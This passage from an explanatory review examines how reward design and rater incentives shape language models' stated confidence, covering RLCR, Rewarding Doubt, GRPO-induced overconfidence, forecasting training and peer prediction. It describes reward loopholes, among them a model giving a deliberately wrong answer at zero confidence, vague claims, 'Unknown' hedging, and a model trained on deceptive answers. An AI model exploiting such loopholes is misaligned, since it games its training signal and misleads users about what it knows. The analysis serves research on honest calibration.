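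$$G(q)=\max_r\,\big[\,q\,S(r,1)+(1-q)\,S(r,0)\,\big]$$

For any fixed report *r*, the expression in brackets is a straight line in *q*. Honest reporting gives the highest line at each *q*. A curve made from the highest of many straight lines can only bend upwards, so *G* is convex.

On a convex curve, the average height at two points is at least the height at their midpoint. So if a forecaster learns to split a group of claims into a likelier half and a less likely half, the average reward can't fall, and if the rule is strictly proper, the reward rises.

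When the reward is the negative Brier score, *G*(*q*) is −*q*(1 − *q*). Splitting the earlier forecaster's 80% group into its 96% and 64% halves raises the average reward by 0.0256, which equals the information that the coarser report lost. Under the log score, the same split raises the average reward by 0.090.

A reward for calibration alone does not favor bold and accurate claims, since a forecaster that always gives the same probability can already get the maximum reward. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model on calibration error alone, it ended up guessing.

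### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

The Brier reward has a loophole for language models because, unlike weather forecasters, they can choose the claim whose probability they report. Accurate confidence earns the most at 0% and 100%, so a model could falsely say that Cómbita dates from 1066, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. An honest attempt with a 45% chance of being right, reported as 45%, would earn about −0.25 on average.

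Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a right answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

$$R=y-(r-y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *r* is the stated confidence. A model that honestly reports a belief *q* expects *q* − *q*(1 − *q*), which is *q*². This always increases with *q*, so the model does best by giving its likeliest answer with an honest confidence.

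The log score doesn't work as well here. Adding it to the same point for correctness gives an expected reward of

$$q+q\ln q+(1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness with squared error (RLCR) | Correctness with log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, a deliberately wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.75 |

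With the log score, a model earns more by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence than by giving its best answer, if that answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that no finite weight on correctness removes this problem, because the log penalty has no upper limit.

The problem shrinks quickly as the weight rises, though. If a right answer earns 5 points instead of 1, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher on average than an honest one only when the best answer has less than about a 1.8% chance of being right. Developers can also limit the penalty by restricting reported confidence to between 1% and 99%. A weight of 4.6 is then enough to ensure that a likelier answer always scores at least as high on average as a less likely one.

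### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model had to answer those without all the evidence. In each response, the model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and stated its confidence.

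They compared RLCR with the same kind of training that rewarded correctness alone. The last three columns give averages for six other datasets, covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
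| Correctness reward with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained on correctness alone had the same AUROC, ECE and Brier score (0.37) as a model that always states 100% confidence. RLCR improved both calibration and AUROC with almost no loss of accuracy. Its confidence was only modestly informative, since its Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.235 for a model that is equally accurate and always states its average accuracy as its confidence.

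The new reward improved calibration much more than prompting the model to analyze its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-trained model to write the same analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when they told it to skip the analysis.

They also trained models on 15,000 maths problems. On maths tests, RLCR gave an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.47 for the correctness reward, with almost the same accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). Fine-tuning the model on 500 examples with written analyses of uncertainty before RLCR raised AUROC to 0.78. But this version was only 43.8% accurate on other subjects, compared with 52.5% for the correctness-trained model.

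Ma and colleagues got less favourable results when they tried RLCR on Qwen3-8B. Across five sets of competition maths problems, the RLCR model had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for an ordinary GRPO model that also stated its confidence. RLCR was more accurate on three of the five sets, but its average accuracy was slightly lower, at 56.5% compared with 57.4%. On the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems, its accuracy was 32.8% compared with 40.0%. On LiveCodeBench v5, a coding benchmark, it was 26.7% compared with 32.0%.

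The *q*² result describes the best possible policy, not what a model learns in a limited training run, so these losses don't contradict it. Ma and colleagues blame the losses on interference between the two goals. Their method, DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a separate reward only to the stated-confidence tokens. Its average accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as ordinary GRPO without stated confidence (60.4%), and its ECE was slightly lower than RLCR's.

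### Training only the confidence

In *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), the model answers a question first. Training then treats that answer as fixed and adjusts only the confidence the model states after it. This makes the log score safe to use, because the model can't increase its reward by switching to a wrong answer.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA with confidence scores from 0 to 10, then tested it on two multiple-choice datasets without further training.

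| Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.859 | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.508 | 0.665 | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.543 | 0.639 | 68.6% | 71.6% |

AUROC rose on all three tests, even on CommonsenseQA, where ECE barely changed, so the training did more than rescale the model's confidence. On TriviaQA, a probe trained on the model's activations had an ECE of 0.019, about as good as the new method's, but its AUROC was lower (0.817). On CommonsenseQA, the probe's AUROC was close to chance (0.537).

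Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tried PPO-M and PPO-C, the repairs that rely on a reward model's judgment. These reached AUROCs of only 0.527 and 0.544 on TriviaQA. The large gap suggests that knowing which answers are right matters more than removing a reward model's bias toward high confidence scores, though the training recipes also differed in other ways.

### How GRPO can spoil a proper reward

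A training algorithm can undo the benefits of a proper scoring rule. Standard GRPO samples several responses to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. The division keeps updates similar in size across questions, but it also changes which confidence report earns the highest reward.

Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of being true, and the model is equally likely to report 80% or 90%. If the claim is true, the Brier reward is 0.03 higher for reporting 90%. If it is false, the reward is 0.17 higher for reporting 80%. The honest report of 80% gets the higher reward on average, because 0.2 × 0.17 is more than 0.8 × 0.03. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes the two gaps the same size. Reporting 90% is then better four times out of five and worse by the same amount the fifth time, so training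 pushes the model towards overconfidence.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed the effect by training Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, with the log score as the reward. Removing standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards lowered ECE from 0.292 to 0.036 and raised AUROC from 0.69 to 0.72, while accuracy hardly changed. In a simpler simulation, standard GRPO pushed every forecast to the lowest or highest value available.

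Damani and colleagues left out the division when they trained RLCR. Ma and colleagues, who found that RLCR's confidence bunched at the extremes, give the standard GRPO formula, which includes the division. If their RLCR runs kept it, it may have caused some of the bunching.

### Training on resolved forecasts

Developers can reward accurate forecasts by training a model on questions whose outcomes are now known. The events must have happened after the model's training data ends, and any news the model is given must come from before the forecast date. A proper scoring rule can then reward each forecast for how well it matched what happened, regardless of what sounded reasonable at the time.

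Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in this way. They started with 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and later added about 100,000 generated ones. They gave the model each question once, in chronological order, along with news headlines, and used the negative Brier score as the reward.

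Standard GRPO again produced extreme forecasts, and 39.3% were below 10% or above 90%. Without dividing by the standard deviation, this share was 7.9%. The table shows results for 1,265 later questions, and lower is better in both columns. ReMax is a reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
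| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Turtel and colleagues report neither AUROC nor resolution, so we can only roughly estimate from the table how much of the Brier score improvement came from resolution. If the calibration gaps were about the same size in every bin, the reliability term would have fallen by only about 0.004 to 0.005, while the Brier score improved by 0.023 to 0.025. Most of the improvement would then have come from higher resolution. If the gaps were very uneven before training, better calibration could explain more of it.

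A simulation of bets against Polymarket prices suggests that the ReMax system's forecasts contained some independent information. When the market price was between 40% and 60%, the system's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When prices were close to 0% or 100%, its bets did no better than chance.

*OpenForecaster* answers open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. It gives one answer and the probability that the answer is right. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) built the model by training Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles.

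Chandak and colleagues first tried the RLCR reward, which they call a Brier score. About 40% of the model's responses were then "Unknown" with almost no confidence, because this reward gives little for finding an unlikely answer. If the model honestly reports its chance *q* of being right, its expected reward is *q*², so an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 more than "Unknown" with zero confidence. Chandak and colleagues then added another point for a right answer, which raised the expected reward to *q* + *q*², or 0.11 for the same answer. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of responses, accuracy improved, and the calibration-sensitive score stayed about the same. Rewarding accuracy alone pushed that score below zero, which is worse than the model would score by stating zero confidence every time.

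In a smaller experiment with 20,000 open-ended training questions, accuracy on new questions rose from 19.3% to 22.4%, and the RLCR score rose from −0.009 to 0.086. Always reporting 22.4% confidence would have scored 0.050 at the new accuracy, so the trained model had a resolution of at least 0.036, about a fifth of the maximum. Before training, the model scored lower than a constant report would have. Resolution didn't necessarily rise, though, because the untrained model's confidence could have been informative but badly scaled.

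In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, the forecasting company Mantic describes training a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event happen before this date?" Mantic gave the model research gathered in advance and rewarded it with the Brier score. Mantic found training steadier with this score than with the log score, perhaps because the Brier score is bounded.

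On questions from a Metaculus tournament, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. The score is a rescaled log score, where always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. According to Mantic, always forecasting 18.8% would earn 22.3, which implies that about 23% of the events happened and that the best constant forecast would score about 23. Compared with that forecast, the model removed about 20% of the uncertainty before training and 30% after, net of its calibration error.

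Resolution was therefore at least 30% of the uncertainty after training, but better calibration could account for some or all of the rise. Without the research material and Mantic's tools for building probability distributions, the same kind of training improved the score by 3 points instead of 7.

### Questions without an answer key

These methods can only be tested on questions with known answers, so the evidence that they transfer to questions without known answers is indirect. RLCR and Rewarding Doubt both made confidence more informative on new subjects. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested their trivia-trained model on questions with several right answers, a type it had not been trained on, and it stated a confidence for each answer. AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.662, and ECE fell from 0.532 to 0.178.

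Training a model on one question format may not improve its forecasts much in another. Chandak and colleagues trained one model only on yes-or-no forecasts and found almost no improvement on open-ended ones. Another model, trained only on open-ended questions, did no better on yes-or-no forecasts from Metaculus. The researchers left out long written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them.

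In free text, a model can also raise its expected reward by being vague. Suppose it thinks there is a 45% chance that Cómbita dates from 1586 and a 99% chance that it dates from the sixteenth century. If the grader would mark either answer correct when true, RLCR's expected reward is 0.20 for the year and 0.98 for the century. Short-answer tests prevent this by requiring a specific answer, but a request for a biography or a market analysis does not.

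Grading a long answer as simply right or wrong gives a model another reason to play safe. Kalai and colleagues' framework counts a response with even one falsehood as an error, though they note that degrees of error would be more natural. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. With a 75% threshold, the model would do better to say nothing. If each claim were graded separately, the same answer would earn 8 points out of 10 on average.

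Developers could also weight each claim's score by its information content, as in the earlier birth-year example, so that vague claims receive less reward. None of the experiments above used such a reward, and someone would still have to check each claim.

Before a forecast resolves, researchers can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. For example, the chances that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%. Chandak and colleagues ran ten such checks on questions about events up to 2028. Training reduced one measure of inconsistency by 15% on average, but consistency between an event and its opposite got worse. Consistency also isn't evidence of knowledge, since a model can make those two probabilities add up to 100% by answering 50% every time.

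Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest using a language model, or a reward model trained on human preferences, to judge answers when no answer key exists. A proper score would then teach the model being trained to predict the judge's verdict, which may differ from the truth. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive answers, so a model trained to predict their verdicts could learn to state about 98% confidence in answers that are right about 75% of the time.

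## How could human raters be led to reward accurate boldness?

When no program can check an answer, developers depend on human judgment. Helping raters catch more errors may not be enough, because raters in preference training usually say only which of two answers is better, and this format can reward exaggeration even when the rater knows the truth.

### Why checking the facts is not enough

A simplified, hypothetical contest illustrates the problem. Two answers make the same claim with different stated confidence, and a rater who knows whether the claim is true picks the answer whose confidence is closer to the truth. The more confident answer therefore wins if the claim is true and loses if it is false.

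Suppose a model believes the claim with probability *q* and states a confidence of *p*. The rival's confidence comes from a distribution *F*, so *F*(*p*) is the chance that the rival states less than *p*. The model's chance of winning is

$$qF(p)+(1-q)\,[1-F(p)]=(1-q)+(2q-1)F(p)$$

If *q* is above one half, this rises with *F*(*p*), so the model does best by stating 100%. If *q* is below one half, the model does best by stating 0%. In the table, the rival is equally likely to state any confidence from 0% to 100%.

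| Model's belief | Chance of winning, honest report | Chance of winning, reporting 100% | Expected Brier score, honest report | Expected Brier score, reporting 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 54% | 64% | 0.230 | 0.360 |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 96% | 92% | 96% | 0.038 | 0.040 |

Exaggeration wins more contests but makes the stated confidence less accurate.

A well-informed rival doesn't change this. Suppose the rival tends to state higher confidence when the claim is true. Raising *p* a little helps against rivals just above *p* if the claim is true, and hurts if it is false. The benefit grows relative to the harm as *p* rises, so the best report is still at one end of the scale.

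The earlier forecaster, whose groups of claims are 96%, 64%, 36% and 4% true, would report 100% for the first two groups and 0% for the other two. Its calibration error would rise from 0 to 0.04, and its resolution would fall from 0.116 to 0.09.

A reward model trained on these choices would also learn to favor the higher stated probability if it couldn't check the claims itself. Among claims that are true 80% of the time, raters choose the higher probability in 80% of comparisons, whether it is higher by 1 percentage point or by 20. Their choices don't record how large each error was.

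### Forecasters who compete for rank

Human forecasters face this contest whenever only the winner gets a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and a rival reports 90%. An honest report of 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which the forecaster thinks is 20% likely, whereas any report above 90% wins if it does.

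In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled forecasters who want both a good score and a better score than someone else. They showed that these forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0% or 100%. This can make well-calibrated people look overconfident, although a reader who allows for the competition can correct their reports.

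The invented contest also shows when recalibration works. Suppose the model earns the negative Brier score plus a bonus of 0.5 for beating the rival in the table. Its best report is then *q* + 0.5(*q* − 0.5), capped at 0% and 100%. A belief of 80% becomes 95%, and a belief of 20% becomes 5%, as in the earlier example of the overclaimer. Recalibration can undo this. If only winning counts, recalibration can't recover the model's beliefs, because 64% and 96% are both reported as 100%.

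A forecaster who knows nothing can also gain from boldness. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) analyses a single event with one informed and one uninformed forecaster. If the informed forecaster knows that the event has a 20% chance, they are most likely to win by reporting 0%. The uninformed forecaster does best by choosing 0% or 100% at random, which wins 35% of the time, compared with 20% for an honest report of 50%.

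Monroe and colleagues found that a clear leader can gain by hedging when a contest covers many events. If a forecaster knows that each of 32 events has a 90% chance, and the rivals report about 50% every time, reporting 70% throughout gives the forecaster a better chance of winning than reporting 90%, because it protects the lead against a run of bad luck. The gain is tiny, since a forecaster who reports 90% loses only if at least ten of the events fail to happen, which has a probability of about 0.08%. But in the single-claim contest, exaggerating an 80% belief raised the chance of winning by 12 percentage points.

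Competitors do act on such incentives. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. According to Witkowski and colleagues, he modelled his rivals' likely entries and then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, also rewarded rank, giving its top 2% "superforecaster" status. Placing high in these contests is evidence of skill, but the probabilities a winner submits may not be their honest beliefs.

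### Recording the margin

Raters could score each answer with a proper scoring rule and record the difference between the scores. Suppose one answer states 80% and another 100% on claims that are true 80% of the time. A rater who only picks a winner chooses the 100% answer whenever the claim is true, which is four times out of five. By the Brier score, the 100% answer is 0.04 better when the claim is true but 0.36 worse when it is false, so the 80% answer is better by 0.04 on average.

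Forecasting contests can use the same principle. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, published in 2004, proposed paying each forecaster according to how far their score is from the average of the others. Witkowski and colleagues turned this into a lottery for a single prize. With two forecasters and *S* equal to one minus the Brier score, the first wins with probability

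$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}(S_1-S_2)$$

A forecaster can't change the rival's score, so an honest report gives the best chance of winning. But luck largely decides the prize. In the example above, the honest forecaster would win 52% of the time. If the contest covers many independent events, the organisers can hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster then becomes more likely to win as the number of events grows.

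For preference training, Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, measured how strongly raters preferred one answer over another by asking how much they would pay to replace one with the other. Raters made more than 25,000 of these judgments and reported that they took 6–10% longer than just picking a winner. Whitfill and Slocum also proved that no training method can always find the preferred model from win-or-lose labels alone, because those labels give correcting a dangerous medical error the same weight as fixing a spelling mistake.

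They then trained one model with ordinary DPO and another with a version of DPO that fits the amounts raters would pay. The table shows how often each model favoured the raters' preferred answer on new pairs.

| Comparisons | Ordinary DPO | DPO with margins |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weight | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by the amount raters would pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
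| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Recording margins made the model rely slightly more on substance and less on style. Both models still did worse than chance on pairs that differed in substance.

Willingness to pay also measures how much a rater likes an answer rather than how accurate it is, so someone who enjoys a confident tone can offer a large sum for it. The payments were hypothetical, so raters lost no money by exaggerating. Whitfill and Slocum divided each rater's amounts by their spread, which stops a rater from gaining influence by naming large sums for everything, but a rater could still inflate the amounts for selected answers.

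For a proper score, the margin has to be calculated from whether the claim is true and how much confidence the answer expresses. This is simple when the confidence is given as "80%" but not when it is given as "probably". The score would also need to give credit for specific claims.

### Paying raters when the truth comes out

Developers could ask raters how likely each claim is to be true, then pay them by a proper scoring rule once someone establishes the answer. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that raters do best by reporting honestly even if the developers check only a few of the reports. Checking claims at random multiplies every expected payment by the same number, the probability of a check, so raters have no reason to change their reports as long as unchecked reports earn a flat fee.

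The choice of claims to check must not depend on whether they turn out to be true. Lehmann describes an analyst who estimates a firm's risk of bankruptcy but gets paid only if the firm survives. The analyst does best by reporting a risk of zero. Raters would have the opposite incentive, to call every claim doubtful, if developers checked a claim only after a user showed that it was false.

The best evidence that Lehmann describes comes from a 2021 trial by Karger and colleagues, in which 1,284 people recruited online worked on ten forecasting tasks. One group earned nothing for accuracy, one was paid according to a proper score based on outcomes, and the third earned more for predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. Both kinds of payment made forecasts significantly more accurate. Paying for outcomes worked slightly better than paying for matching the panel, but the difference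 could have been due to chance.

Outcome-based pay is a weak incentive for forecasts about the distant future, because a payment decades away is worth little now. The panel makes it possible to pay people before the event happens, but people who know something they expect the panel to miss have a reason to withhold it. The trial also tested ordinary participants predicting experts, which may work better than raters predicting one another.

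People don't always respond to a payment rule as theory predicts. Lecture slides by Healy and Kagel report very little misreporting on easy questions under two payment methods designed to encourage honesty. They contrast this with a 2022 study by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, in which people misreported less when the experimenters didn't explain the incentives. Developers would therefore need to test a payment rule on real raters. They should also avoid giving a bonus only to the most accurate rater, since that would recreate the contest for rank.

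### Time, sources and a reason to use them

Even an honest, calibrated rater can make a model hedge if the rater knows less than the model. If developers reward the model using the Brier score but replace the outcome with the rater's probability, the model does best by stating the average probability that raters give to such claims.

Suppose the model is the earlier forecaster who can sort claims into groups that are 80% and 20% true, and the rater is the less informed forecaster, who puts one claim in six in the wrong group and reports 70% or 30%. When the model assigns a claim 80%, the rater says 70% five times out of six and 30% otherwise. The model does best by stating the average, 63%. For its 20% claims, it should state 37%. These reports are close to the earlier hedger's 60% and 40%. More time and better sources would bring the rater's probabilities closer to the model's, so the model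 would gain less by hedging.

Instructions can also cause hedging. Ouyang and colleagues told the InstructGPT raters to reward epistemic humility, and suspected that this was partly why the model hedged on simple questions. Raters following such an instruction would reward a blanket disclaimer as much as a justified doubt. A better instruction would use the ranking that Fein and colleagues set for reward models, with unhedged correct answers at the top and unhedged wrong answers at the bottom. To apply it, raters would have to find out which answers are correct.

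Checking takes effort that companies can't see. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe expert review as the industry's usual quality control. It works poorly for preferences, because a careful rater may legitimately disagree with the expert. They propose testing whether raters agree with themselves. This can expose random clicking, but it would miss a rater who always chooses the more confident answer, because that rater would be consistent.

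Another method is to hide "golden questions" with known answers among the ordinary ones and pay a bonus to raters who pass. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested this on 90 people. They compared obvious attention checks, such as "Please select the first option", with golden questions that looked like the rest of the work. Passing the realistic questions was a better sign that someone's other ratings were accurate.

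The realistic questions came from pairs where a reward model strongly favored one answer. This is an easy way to find clear cases, but it could carry over the reward model's bias toward confident wording. A rater who correctly preferred a hedged wrong answer to an unhedged wrong one might fail the test. To reward accurate boldness, developers would need golden questions with independently checked facts, including some where the more confident answer is wrong and some where the more hesitant one is needlessly vague.

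Raters can also aim just above the pass mark. When a company uses more golden questions, a careful rater becomes almost certain to pass, and can then put in less effort with little risk. In these researchers' model, the company's loss from not seeing raters' effort shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) for *n* questions. Their companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs*, shows that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* when pay rises steadily with measured quality. Going from 25 to 100 questions would cut the loss by a factor of about 2.4 with a pass mark and 4 with steadily rising pay, if these long-run rates hold for so few questions. As in forecasting contests, incentives are better when rewards depend on how well someone scores than when they depend only on passing a cutoff.

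Raters may also try to spot the golden questions and save their effort for those. The golden questions paper therefore recommends using a few tens to about a hundred, in the same format as the other questions. Having experts check the facts would make each golden question more expensive, but a company could reuse them across many raters until they leaked.

Poor working conditions could undermine all of these checks. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that such conditions can change what raters notice, tolerate and reward. If many raters work under the same pressure, their errors may be biased in the same direction, and adding raters won't average them out. The paper presents this as a plausible hypothesis to test. If it is right, a tight quota could lead a whole team to judge by tone because tone is quick to assess.

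### Payments when nobody knows the answer

When nobody can check a claim in time, the simplest way to pay raters for judging it is to reward agreement with other raters, but this can favour vagueness. In Lehmann's example, someone labelling a photograph recognises an Iberian lynx but expects the other raters to recognise only that it is a lynx. The more specific label is correct but unlikely to match theirs, so the rater can expect to earn more by answering "lynx".

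Peer prediction tries to avoid this by rewarding an answer for how much it helps to predict someone else's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer $A_t$ before and after seeing another participant's answer $A_s$. The second participant earns

$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t)$$

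A common answer earns little when it matches, because the expert already expected it. A specific answer can earn more even when it doesn't match, because it can make the other answer easier to predict. For example, "lynx" is easy to predict from "Iberian lynx", but "lynx" is little help in predicting "Iberian lynx".

Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then ran DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers chosen by their peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and no access to the right answers. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

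Scoring 37,000 questions with peer prediction took 20–80 GPU hours, compared with 10–30 for the direct judge. The training had little effect on models that hadn't learned to deceive. The experiment measured the models' accuracy but not whether their confidence matched it, so it doesn't show that peer prediction would remove needless hedges.

Shared habits are a bigger problem. Suppose two raters judge whether claims are true, each is right 80% of the time, and half the claims are true. If their mistakes are independent, they agree 68% of the time and receive an average reward of 0.066 each by the formula above. Now suppose half the claims sound confident, and both raters call exactly those claims true. They always agree, and once the expert has learned this, they each receive 0.693, about ten times the reward for judging truth. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty brings the highest reward,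 but their proof doesn't cover collusion, which they leave as an open problem.

People whose pay depends on one another's reports can learn to coordinate instead of reporting honestly. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues recruited more than 3,000 online workers for a game in which each player privately received one of two kinds of sweet and then reported which it was. Under one payment rule, honest players could expect $0.91 a round, but players who all gave the same report, whatever they had received, earned $1.20 or $1.50. In games where identical reports paid more than honest ones, most players coordinated on them. When the rules were changed so that identical reports paid badly, players stopped making them but still didn't become honest. Most players were consistently honest when their pay didn't depend on one another's reports.

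Coordination has also occurred outside the laboratory. In a forum comment about a forecasting project that scored surveys by peer prediction, Twardy wrote that the organisers found a coordinated "attack" behind about a third of the surveys in one round. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways to encourage honesty when the correct answer is unknown, and concludes that the evidence for them is too sparse and weak to recommend them yet. Many are also too complicated for participants to understand.

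### Raters without a preference

All of these schemes assume that raters have a judgment to report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often have none. People answer survey questions even when they have no opinion, and they form preferences on the spot from whatever seems relevant.

The researchers looked for raters who had scored nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to the same exchange, "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, one rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls.

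Of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges in PRISM, 57% were attributed to raters with no real preference. Because the sample contained only inconsistent ratings, this figure doesn't estimate the share of all annotations made without a preference. The PluriHarms comparison used only seven pairs of prompts. But the inconsistency was systematic, with less consistent raters judging prompts to be less harmful. Removing those raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, though it is still unknown whether this would produce a better reward model.

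Ghafouri and colleagues reject carelessness as the explanation because the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks. If they are right, a bonus for effort may not help, since a rater with no preference between two tones can't reveal one by working harder. Asking how much they would pay only puts a number on a passing impression. Repeating the question would identify some of these raters, but not those who consistently understand "helpful" in different ways from one another.

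The critique is weaker for factual claims. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. A rater may have no settled view on whether "probably" sounds better than a plain statement, but can still look up when Cómbita was founded. Developers could therefore ask raters separately whether each claim is true, how specific it is and how much confidence it conveys, then calculate the reward from those judgments. Raters' preferences would then decide only matters such as tone and layout, which facts can't settle.
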